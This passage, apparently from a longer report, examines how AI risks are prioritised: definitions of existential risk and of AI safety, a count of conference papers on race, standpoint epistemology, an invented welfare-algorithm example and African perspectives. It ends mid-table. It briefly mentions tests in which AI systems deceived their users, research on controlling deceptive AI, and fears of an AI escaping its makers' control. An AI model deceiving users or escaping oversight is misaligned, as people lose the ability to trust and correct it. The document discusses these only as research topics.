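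A panel that held diffuse harms to a strict standard and tail risks to a lenient one would move the tail risks up its list, even if everyone reported the evidence honestly. Cremer and Kemp suspect that existential risk researchers do something similar. They say the field often ranks AI above climate change partly because there is so little data on AI that researchers can imagine complete stories in which it kills everyone, and nobody can yet rule them out. A lenient standard may be right for an irreversible harm, because M is then enormous. But that leniency already reflects a judgment about severity, so counting severity again in the final score would give it too much weight.

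The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do about it. The Delphi panelists did roughly that, which removes much of the problem Rudner raised.

Before anyone can estimate a probability, somebody has to choose the event, the period and the evidence to consider. A five-year period leaves out the later effects of harms that build up over decades. Cremer and Kemp object to asking of each hazard whether it could kill everyone, because real disasters spread through weak institutions and combine with one another. They would ask how much an event adds to the overall chance of extinction. For example, ten years of wrongful denials by a faulty benefits system might leave fewer people willing to trust their government in a pandemic, though nobody expects the system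 itself to end humanity. The loss of trust is speculative, but a panel that asks only about direct causes will never estimate its effect. Once the panel has chosen a question, however, the right answer doesn't depend on what its members want.

### Existential risk as lost future value

"Existential risk" relies on ethical assumptions more than any other term in the dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2013 as a risk of intelligent life's premature extinction, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Other writers define it as a risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, or a large fraction of expected value. Cremer and Kemp pointed out in 2021 that these definitions treat lost future value as the tragedy, and the suffering and death of people now alive as secondary.

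They trace the definitions to three beliefs, which together they call the techno-utopian approach. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to turn themselves into longer-lived and more capable beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, whoever enjoys it, so creating happy people counts as a gain. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

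Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. By this definition, another billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would belong in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this absurd, and they are probably right.

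Counting future people also makes extinction risk dominate the calculation. One low estimate they cite is that 10^16 people could still live even if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10 expected lives, which is more than everyone now alive. In the earlier example, with a 0.001% chance of extinction, a wrongful denial had to be as bad as losing four months of life to count for more. With future people included, each denial would have to be worse than 10,000 deaths.

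Cremer and Kemp argue that these values are unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were men. That survey is old and is weak evidence about the people who now work on AI risk.

Some definitions are meant to be neutral. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined and proposes that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is. For example, a transhumanist would see a halt to AI development as a threat, while someone else would see it as the safe choice. They add that a vague definition can be worse than Bostrom's explicit one because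 it hides the values behind it.

An unrepresentative moral view can still be right, as opposition to slavery was in the early eighteenth century. Cremer and Kemp agree that representativeness has no bearing on whether a moral view is true, but they argue that it is reckless to rely on a single contested view when nobody knows which view is correct.

Research communities can reasonably specialize. Cancer researchers aren't blamed for neglecting heart disease, but they don't usually tell a health ministry how to divide its whole budget. Cremer and Kemp note that ideas from existential risk research have reached a British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General. Specialists who advise governments on priorities are comparing harms outside their field, so they can no longer justify neglecting those harms by saying they specialize.

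Human extinction is bad on nearly every moral view, so the charge of unrepresentative ethics has limited force against concern about it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects the idea that preventing future lives is itself wrong, but she still thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and distress it could cause. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people want to avoid extinction. Even counting only people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The charge has more force against worries about stagnation or an unambitious future. It has little against the Delphi panel, whose members estimated deaths, financial losses and other harms by 2030, because those estimates don't depend on transhumanism.

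### What "AI safety" covers

How a field is defined also affects rankings, because it influences which harms its members study and whom governments invite as experts. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare several definitions. The broadest, which they call the Safety Conception, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on discrimination and privacy belongs to the field just as work on rogue machines does. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly or only to catastrophes from future systems.

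Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers say they accept the broad definition but use the narrow one in their work. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, first listed accidents, misuse and other harms, then described existential risks as the field's particular concern. They argue that researchers should work with the broad definition, because it explains what the field's projects have in common and because a narrow one may lead governments to ignore people who could reduce harm.

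*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm to people, environments or institutions when nobody is attacking the system. An algorithm that wrongly stops someone's benefits would then clearly be a safety failure. A terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen, which usually ranks as the more severe harm, would fall mostly to the separate field of security.

Broadening the label "AI safety" would not by itself redirect funding or help everyone whom AI has harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that even their broad definition excludes some work on power, legitimacy and justice for victims, because that work doesn't aim to reduce harm. Separate fields with separate budgets could also work well enough, as long as somebody compares them. The risk of confusion is greatest when people use one term in two senses, for example when a parliament funds "AI safety"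 with all harms in mind and the money goes to researchers who study only catastrophes.

### Counting the papers that mention race

In November 2026, Silva and Serena Oduro published *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), a quantitative test of the complaint that the field excludes racial harm. They examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Their starting point was the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. If AI safety had inherited that habit, they expected its researchers to ignore harm to Black people, and they specified in advance which results would count against this prediction.

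Language models read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. After a second check, 2,182 papers remained in safety and 4,226 in ethics. Safety had grown from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly more than ethics. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities. The two classes also differed in whom and what they studied:

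| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The most striking figure, zero papers out of 2,182, also depends most on the method. Each paper could have only one class, and the instructions defined research on discrimination as ethics. A paper on racial bias in language models was therefore classed as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro concede that this part of the result is "partly true by construction", and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the labels.

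One measure is how often safety papers mention race, but it depends on the labels, because the sorting decides which papers count as safety papers. Another is vocabulary. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because "bias" and "fairness" counted as ethical vocabulary and it is hard to write about racial bias without using the word "bias". The third measure, where the papers appeared, is more reliable, and it shows that ethics and safety research are separate. Three small ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all papers, while the four big machine-learning conferences published 30 race-focused papers in six years.

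The most persuasive evidence comes from a few papers on safety measures that backfired. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case the training meant to make a model behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety techniques by any definition, but the papers were published as ethics research, so a researcher who reads only safety papers might never hear of them.

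Other results fit the critics' account less well. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. The growth of safety research didn't shrink their share, although the share of ethics papers as a whole fell at the larger conferences.

Papers on catastrophic risks were also scarce, with only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealing with deceptive AI, methods of controlling it, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro call this low number surprising. There were nine times as many papers about race, so these conferences don't support the claim that tail risks dominate AI research. But 28 is an undercount. Another 1,159 papers were about interpreting models or training them to behave as intended, and many people do such work because they fear a catastrophe. The study also left out workshops, preprints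 and company reports, where a good deal of research on catastrophic risk appears.

Company policies support the complaint more than the paper counts do. Leading developers publish frameworks listing the model abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee. A company could answer that discrimination law already applies to its products and that triggers suit dangers that appear suddenly. This is reasonable where the law works, but a claimant who doesn't know that an algorithm refused her can't easily sue.

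Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake and has nothing to do with severity. Their data can't show this, because they never measured severity. Their case is stronger when they quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues will "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. That is true, but it doesn't account for likelihood, so it would put extinction at the top of every list even if the chance were one in a trillion.

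### The argument from eugenics

Silva and Oduro attribute the field's boundaries to its history, as told by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the ambition to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the movements' values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters ranked people by supposed worth and intelligence. In their view, racist and ableist attitudes from that period remain common among people who build AGI, and talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability.

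Critics reject the grouping, including Ozy Brennan, who objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. A longtermist who wants to halt AI development and a transhumanist who wants to speed it up can hardly share a plan for the future. Even an accurate history of these philosophies wouldn't refute a claim about extinction, because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true.

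We can still use history to look for mistakes. If researchers borrowed the idea that intelligence is a single quantity from people who used it to rank races, it makes sense to check whether their forecasts depend on that idea. An argument that a system with more of this quantity will inevitably overpower everyone with less would deserve a second look, but the idea's history wouldn't weaken an argument based on tests in which AI systems deceived their users.

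Gebru and Torres end their paper by urging researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write proper safety procedures. Many people who fear extinction from AI want much the same thing.

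## What standpoint theory claims affected people know

The fourth premise of the critics' argument is that people in affected communities know things that bear on the ranking of AI risks. Its main philosophical support is standpoint theory, a family of views about how social position affects what people can know. Most defenders of the theory hold that marginalized people, those a society keeps from power and resources, are often better placed than others to understand how that exclusion works. This is a weaker claim than the theory's reputation suggests.

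### From Marx to feminist philosophy

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces the idea to Hegel's reflections on what can be learned about slavery from a slave's life but not from a master's. Marx, Engels and the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács applied it to class, arguing that workers were better placed than factory owners to see how the owners exploited them. In the 1970s several feminist thinkers independently asked whether something similar was true of women.

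The sociologist Dorothy Smith observed that women did most of the cleaning and the care of children and the sick, which freed men in ruling groups for abstract work. Because these men rarely did such work, they tended to see it as part of nature and left it out of their theories of society. Nancy Hartsock developed a feminist version of the Marxist argument in 1983. In 1986, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within", who knew white institutions from the inside without belonging to them.

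Harding's advice is to "start thought from marginalized lives". Anyone can do this, because it means taking questions from these lives, and the answers may lie elsewhere. A researcher might start by asking why a woman's benefits have stopped and find the explanation in a contract between a ministry and a software company.

Harding calls such a starting point necessary, though not sufficient, for making research as objective as possible. That may be too strong. An American healthcare algorithm underrated Black patients' needs, but those patients didn't know it was assessing them, so they could hardly have reported the problem. Harding could reply that whoever thought to compare Black and white patients was already starting from the right question.

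### The three theses

Philosophers now usually describe standpoint theory as a bundle of three theses, as Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, and Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, both do:

1. **Situated knowledge.** People's social location shapes and limits what they know, through the experiences they have, the material conditions they live in and the concepts available to them.
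2. **Achievement.** A standpoint does not come with a social location. People have to achieve it, by critically examining how relations of power shape what they and others know.
3. **Epistemic advantage.** On some subjects, a marginalized position can put people in a better position to know than a dominant one does.

Toole divides the third thesis in two, because an advantage may come from a social location or from an achieved standpoint. In one of her examples, which Milanovich borrows, two students attend a college in a Manhattan tower. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, has to wait for the elevator and then for someone to open a door that has no automatic button. Janie takes the stairs and says in the college's accessibility survey that things seem fine.

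Elsabeth can answer the survey better, but Milanovich thinks this advantage comes only from her location. Elsabeth might achieve a standpoint by working out with others why the college built the tower that way, who else faces the same barriers, and why she had felt ashamed to complain.

### Why marginalization does not guarantee knowledge

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, reports that all sides agree a workable standpoint theory must avoid the thesis of automatic epistemic privilege, the claim that the oppressed know best. She doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held this thesis, though people often take it to be what the theory means in public arguments. She also rejects essentialism, here the idea that all members of a group, such as women, share a nature that gives them a common way of knowing. Hartsock's early appeal to psychoanalysis came closest to this. In 1986, Harding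 objected to theories of this kind because the traits they attributed to women closely resembled those that other writers attributed to Africans of both sexes.

People can believe the stories that justify their own treatment, so it is implausible that being affected by a system automatically gives them a better understanding of it. A benefits claimant who has heard for years that claimants are cheats may assume that a fraud alert about her neighbour is correct.

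Oppression can also deprive people of the knowledge they need to explain it. Wylie takes this point from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who observed that being denied an education is often part of being oppressed. Workers in Mexico's export factories know in detail how managers get the most work out of them, but they may not know why investors moved the factory there from West Virginia or why it might move to Indonesia next.

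Wylie therefore treats epistemic advantage as relative to a task. Good research has several virtues, including close fit with local evidence, application to a wide range of cases, and explanatory power, but nobody can maximize them all at once. The factory workers' knowledge is deeper than an economist's but narrower. Estimating how often AI systems wrongly stop benefits takes broad knowledge, while describing what happens to a family afterwards takes deep knowledge.

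### Where the advantage comes from

Marginalized people tend to have more experience of the treatment in question. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, gives the example of a woman in a philosophy department, who can probably judge better than a man whether the department is sexist. She has seen more of the relevant behaviour because some of it was directed at her. However, personal experience is a poor guide to frequency. Someone who has suffered one wrongful decision knows that such decisions happen, but she can't tell from her own case whether they make up 1% of all decisions or 20%.

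People at the bottom of a hierarchy also have a stronger motive to understand how it works, while those who benefit from it may prefer not to know. Tilton adds that degrading stereotypes conflict with what marginalized people know about themselves, which gives them a reason to look for a better account. But a strong motive to find an explanation can lead someone to accept the wrong one, and exhausted people may stop looking.

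Collins's outsiders within have to understand two worlds, their own and that of the people with power over them. Wylie illustrates this with Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*, whose heroine is a Black domestic worker for a rich white family in North Carolina. The family doesn't need to know anything about Blanche's life, but she learns about theirs because they talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She learns more from their rubbish and errands, checks her suspicions with other Black residents who know the local white families, and solves a murder that her employers are trying to hide.

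A novel can show how such an advantage might work, but not that people often have one. Wylie also offers a real case from archaeology. The first generations of archaeologists that were more than 20% women brought neglected questions about gender into the field. Yet nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Their position seems to have given them an advantage without a feminist standpoint, but feminism was changing other disciplines at the same time, so their position may not be the whole explanation.

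Knowing two worlds requires access to both, which Blanche had because she was inside the family's house. Someone assessed by an algorithm may never meet anyone who built it, and nobody discusses its design in front of her. She has to learn the agency's rules to get by, but she may know much less about the software than Blanche knew about the family.

Finally, some philosophers think that living through a wrong teaches people something they could not learn by studying it. This is the most disputed of the four sources.

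### Lidal Dror on the limits of the advantage

The philosopher Lidal Dror distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the advantage thesis, and Larson (2026) quotes both in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*. In the weak version, marginalized people tend to be better placed than others to know how their marginalization works. In the strong version, their social location itself gives them this advantage.

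Dror accepts only the weak version. He argues that oppression is wrong largely because of objective facts that anyone can in principle discover, such as whether people receive equal treatment and whether others restrict their freedom. Oppressed people are more likely to know these facts because they usually have more relevant experience and more reason to care, but other people can acquire the same evidence. Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what an experience is like.

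He also draws a moral conclusion. If privileged people could learn about oppression, they are often to blame for not having done so.

*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post on how to choose informants, considers two people from the same racial minority, one of whom has escaped discrimination because she grew up very rich or has only just immigrated. An investigator who knows this should ask the other one, because race is only a rough substitute for the experiences, motives and contacts that provide the advantage. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò similarly distinguishes elite members of oppressed groups from the rest. An AI risk panel that wanted to know about automated welfare decisions would therefore do better to recruit people who had been subject to them than to recruit by race or sex alone.

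In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) accepts much of Dror's argument but thinks it overlooks why historians' lectures can't replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony, even if historians know more about the Holocaust's causes. Vanello argues that this is because survivors understand what it means to build a life and a sense of oneself around having suffered that wrong. This pain is part of what made the Holocaust evil, so survivors understand something about the wrong itself as well as their feelings about it.

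Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, go further, arguing that some knowledge of oppression is emotional at root and in principle inaccessible to dominant groups. They give the example of a woman who feels uneasy at a sexist compliment although she has learned that she should feel flattered. Her unease makes her aware that something is wrong before she can explain it.

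If they are right, a panel of professionals will never fully understand some harms. That matters for severity, because how bad a harm is depends partly on what it is like to suffer it. But ranking harms may not require full understanding. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can learn from patients that it hurts more than a sprained ankle. Similarly, panel members could learn that losing an income for three months is worse than they had supposed, if they ask claimants and believe them.

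The advantage Dror describes is in understanding how marginalization works. It doesn't extend to every subject on which a marginalized person has an opinion, and extending it to future catastrophes would need a separate argument. But Tilton warns against drawing the boundary too confidently. She agrees with Wylie that only empirical research can settle which subjects marginalization helps people understand, because prevailing beliefs may hide connections that nobody has thought to look for.

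### Toole's comparison with expertise

Toole tries to demystify the advantage by comparing it with ordinary differences in expertise. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They are epistemic peers, meaning that they were equally likely to be right. If one had drunk too much or hadn't seen the bill, the other would have an advantage. In general, a person has an epistemic advantage on a question if she has more relevant evidence or handles it more competently.

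In Toole's account, a standpoint also requires something like training. She means consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences, look for patterns and develop concepts to describe them. Carmita Wood's group did this when it named sexual harassment. Colorism, or discrimination by shade of skin, is another such concept. A reader who has this concept is more likely to notice that magazines put light-skinned Black actresses on their covers more often than dark-skinned ones.

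People outside the group can also take part in this training. Toole concludes that belonging to a marginalized group is neither necessary nor sufficient for the knowledge a standpoint provides.

One weakness of the comparison is that medical training has outside checks. Examiners can fail a student, and a wrong diagnosis may become obvious when the patient gets worse. Toole admits that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint. Without a check, a group that compares experiences may agree on a mistake. For example, claimants in an online forum might conclude that an agency's software stops people's payments because they telephoned the helpline, when people with complicated claims are more likely both to telephone and to have their payments stopped.

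One of Toole's own examples shows the limits of experience without training. A patient with a racing heart and a flushed face thinks he is having panic attacks, but his doctor reads the same file and infers high blood pressure. The patient knows his symptoms better than anyone, but he lacks the training to identify their cause. People harmed by AI systems may often know the harm well, too, without knowing what causes it.

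### Can privileged people know?

Tilton objects to a view that she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, in which people in dominant positions can never learn important things about oppression they don't suffer. She derives it from two claims that standpoint theorists have made:

1. Only people in a marginalized position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face serious limits on what they can know.

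Anyone who accepts both claims has to conclude that dominant people can't overcome their ignorance. Tilton rejects the first claim, citing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's influential 1975 book on rape relied on the racist myth of the Black rapist, according to the activist and scholar Angela Davis. The historian Gerda Lerner had already criticized that myth in 1972, so being white can't have made Brownmiller's mistake inevitable.

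Tilton also thinks the disadvantage thesis gives privileged people an excuse. They can say they cannot understand racism, get credit for modesty and leave the work to others. An AI researcher who says that discrimination is not for him to judge, but still helps to rank it against other risks, would be using this excuse.

Tilton instead holds that standpoints come in degrees and that people can get closer to one by reading, questioning stereotypes, and talking to those who have the experience. If so, critics can't dismiss a risk panel merely because its members are privileged, but they can ask what the members have done to learn about harms they haven't suffered.

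### Bright and the majority vote

Liam Kofi Bright wants to abandon the achievement thesis. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), he argues that on questions important to a marginalized group, the majority view of its members often deserves deference. Milanovich explains that Bright suspects that requiring achievement lets academics decide the answer in advance, because they can dismiss marginalized people who disagree with them as not having achieved a standpoint.

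Bright's argument relies on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) × n! / (k! (n − k)!) over every k greater than n/2, where k is the number of people who answer correctly. This gives:

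| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large group's majority vote on a question will almost certainly be right if its members are even slightly better than a coin toss, and almost certainly wrong if they are slightly worse. Bright's argument therefore depends on their experience putting them above 50%. This is plausible for questions about whether an agency's letters are comprehensible, but much less so for questions about how its software works. The votes must also be fairly independent, which they are not if a hundred claimants have read the same false rumour.

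Milanovich objects that a majority may have absorbed misinformation, prejudice against other groups or contempt for itself. A vote would record such beliefs without explaining how people came to hold them, which a standpoint is supposed to do.

The disagreement matters for AI because a vote might not produce the ranking that critics expect. The eight-country survey found enthusiasm for AI in Brazil, India and Nigeria, so voters there might rank its risks low. A critic might reply that the enthusiasts haven't yet thought critically about their position. That could be true, but Bright warns about this kind of reply, and a critic who makes it needs evidence that the enthusiasts are mistaken.

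Milanovich and Bright may be describing methods for different purposes. Polling claimants is a good way to find out what they have experienced and what they want, but finding out why a system treats them as it does requires the kind of investigation that Milanovich defends.

### Objections from outside the theory

One objection is that the theory is circular. To find out who has the advantage, we first have to know who is marginalized. But if marginalized people are the best judges of marginalization, we would have to consult them before we knew who they were. We can avoid this circularity by using income, imprisonment rates and access to courts, which anyone can measure. For an AI system, it is even simpler to list the people it made decisions about. The circularity is harder to avoid for achieved standpoints if the only sign that someone has achieved one is that she agrees with others who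 claim to have done so.

Marginalized groups also disagree with one another. Workers who read abusive posts may want stricter filters for toxic language, while speakers of African American English may want looser ones because the filters remove their harmless posts. Both groups can be right about the harm they know, and a panel that heard from only one would miss the harm to the other. But neither group's experience shows how to weigh the two harms, and a vote would decide the question by group size.

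The political scientist Yascha Mounk asked whether oppression cuts people off from relevant knowledge. His guest, Fraser, replied that academic writers are acutely aware of this problem. Narayan's remarks on education support Fraser's reply, but acknowledging the problem doesn't solve it. On some questions, people could lose more knowledge through oppression than they gain.

We would need causal evidence to find out which effect is larger, and there is little of it. In *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, Jeong (2024) complains that nobody had explicitly stated the advantage thesis as a causal theory. Jeong argues that the thesis is a distinct claim only if it means that marginalization makes people strictly better at inquiry, at least on certain subjects and with other factors equal. A good test would compare how people with similar education but different degrees of marginalization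 do on questions with known answers.

Research on older hazards comes close to such a test, and its results are mixed. Women and nonwhite Americans judged the risks of smoking more accurately than white men did, but they judged the risks of computer screens less accurately. This looks more like a general tendency to see danger than like better knowledge. However, the theory predicts an advantage in understanding how oppression works, and neither hazard has much to do with that.

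Jeong contrasts the advantage thesis with an argument for including marginalized people that assumes less. People from different backgrounds have different biases, so a group of them is less likely to agree on a shared error. The group will also have more information and notice more of its own assumptions. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, for example, identified patterns that European and American economists had missed, partly because he was interested in Argentine data and could collect them. The argument doesn't depend on Prebisch being a better economist than the others. Similarly, a risk panel of only policy specialists could gain from adding welfare claimants even if the claimants were no better than the specialists at judging evidence.

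### An automated welfare system

Consider an invented agency that uses software to score benefit claims for signs of fraud. It stops payment on the claims with the highest scores until a caseworker has reviewed them. A claimant, a caseworker and an engineer would each know different things about its failures:

| Person | Best placed to know | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | What she could not pay for while the money was stopped | Severity |
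| Claimant | Why she, or people she knows, never appealed | Likelihood |
| Claimant | Which innocent circumstances look suspicious, such as irregular wages | Likelihood |
| Caseworker | How long reviews take and who suffers most from the delay | Severity |
| Caseworker | Whether staff have the time and the nerve to overrule a score | Likelihood |
| Engineer | What data the score uses and how often it was wrong in tests | Likelihood |
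| Engineer | Whether one faulty update could stop many payments at once | Both |

The claimant's knowledge is relevant to judging the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. Suppose the agency stops 10,000 payments in a year and 600 claimants appeal successfully. An engineer who counts only successful appeals as errors will put the error rate at 6%. A claimant who gave up on the appeal form, and knows others who did the same, has good reason to think that estimate is too low.

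She can't say by how much, because she doesn't know how typical her friends are. But her report gives the agency a reason to survey a random sample of people whose payments it stopped. If the survey showed that only a quarter of those wrongly cut off had appealed, and that everyone in that quarter had won, the number of errors would be 600 / 0.25 = 2,400 and the error rate would be 24%. Harding recommends this procedure of taking a question from a claimant's life and looking for the answer elsewhere.

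The same survey would improve the estimate of severity. The agency may record each of the 2,400 errors as a late payment. If 5% of these claimants lost their homes while they waited, the agency's records would omit 120 evictions.

The claimant may be wrong about the cause. She might blame the software for an error a clerk made when typing her address, and the engineer could check this in the system's logs. The caseworker sees many more cases than the claimant and knows more about their consequences than the engineer, so she may be the closest in this example to Collins's outsider within. But she works for the agency and may hesitate to report that she approves scores without reading the files.

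The engineer's knowledge matters most for a failure that hasn't happened yet. If every office in the country runs the same software, one bad update could stop a million payments overnight. The engineer can estimate how likely that is, and a claimant can describe what one stopped payment does to a household. Neither knows from experience what would happen if a million households needed emergency loans and food banks in the same week.

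## What writers from the Global South say about AI risk

Many people affected by AI live in countries that neither build the leading systems nor write the rules for them. Critics of the risk rankings often call these countries the Global South, a loose term for most of Africa and Latin America, the poorer parts of Asia, and the Pacific islands. Writers from these regions mostly agree that people there have too little say over AI, but they disagree about which risks deserve more attention. Some think African governments worry too little about the most severe ones.

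### Colonial patterns in AI

In *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), two researchers at the AI company DeepMind and one at Oxford argued that AI repeats habits of colonial rule. They use the term "coloniality" for power relations that outlast colonialism. Colonial governments took land and labour, and tested new medical and scientific practices in their colonies. The researchers see a similar pattern when companies pay people in former colonies very little to label the data that AI systems learn from, or test unproven systems on people who can't easily object.

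Their clearest case is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used personal data to influence voters. They report that it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British ones. It chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Researchers call exporting a harmful practice to a place with fewer safeguards "ethics dumping". The dates fit this account better for Nigeria than for Kenya, which voted nine months after the 2016 American election, when the company had already worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

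Mohamed and colleagues ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies. If people judged the same interference to be more severe once the victims were American, that would be good evidence for the critics of the rankings. But people also had new evidence, because a former employee did not take the story to the newspapers until 2018.

How much the colonial history adds to the explanation is debatable. A company looking for low wages and weak laws would probably go to the same places even if it knew nothing about their past. Mohamed and colleagues could reply that colonial rule helps explain why wages are low and laws weak there. They also find the pattern inside rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed its child welfare algorithms at Māori families, and the American firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without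 public approval. Both explanations predict that the early failures of new systems will harm the people with the least protection, and a ranking based on incidents reported in rich countries would miss many of those failures.

They are more cautious in criticizing data labelling, which they say also brings poor regions economic development and flexible work. They call autonomous weapons and the safety of highly advanced AI critical issues. But they criticize the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines, for concentrating on these issues without recognizing that people in the conflict zones of developing countries feel such dangers first.

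### African priorities inside the safety agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, want African countries to join the field of AI safety and widen it. Their definition of the field includes existential risks as well as social and environmental ones. The 25 researchers took the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that several governments support, and filled them with African cases from news reports and earlier research:

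| Category | Examples from Africa |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Police cameras that recognize faces in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where activists fear surveillance of opponents; propaganda by armed groups; the theft of AI-enabled weapons from army bases |
| Malfunction | Moderation software that missed hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war; models trained mainly on Western data |
| Systemic risks | Lost call-centre work in countries such as Kenya and Ghana; dependence on American and Chinese companies; electronic waste |

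The list mixes diffuse harms with severe ones. The examples under its "loss of control" heading are drone accidents and weapons falling into the hands of groups such as Boko Haram, whereas readers of the extinction debate would expect an AI system that escapes its makers' control.

Some of the paper's evidence is weak. For instance, it states that AI-altered audio clips inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, but the source it cites is a BBC article about false claims over academic qualifications. A later paper on African AI policy repeats the example and cites this one, so a reader of both might count one poorly supported claim twice.

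Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, to find out what governments were doing. Of the 41 African countries surveyed, 11 (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Africa had the lowest average of any region on this measure. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds of activity the index covers: official policies, government action and work by groups outside government. Data collection ended in November 2023, so the index leaves out later steps such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy.

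They propose five remedies:

1. Governments should base AI policy on human rights and protect the people most vulnerable to its economic and social effects.
2. African countries should set up a joint AI safety institute.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public about AI and its risks.
4. Researchers should build an early warning system for fake content and manipulation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
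5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The proposed African AI safety institute would study local systems and test the most advanced foreign ones for dangerous abilities. Such tests need a lot of computing power, but Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Rumman Chowdhury, who attributed worry about AI catastrophes to privilege, had already called for an African institute, so people can support one without sharing the field's fear of extinction.

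### Do African governments neglect the severe risks?

Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan think African governments pay too little attention to AI safety. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), published in July, they read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, all issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They rated each country's documents for tone, for emphasis on development and for attention to safety. The safety ratings came out like this:

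| Attention to safety | Strategies and frameworks | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

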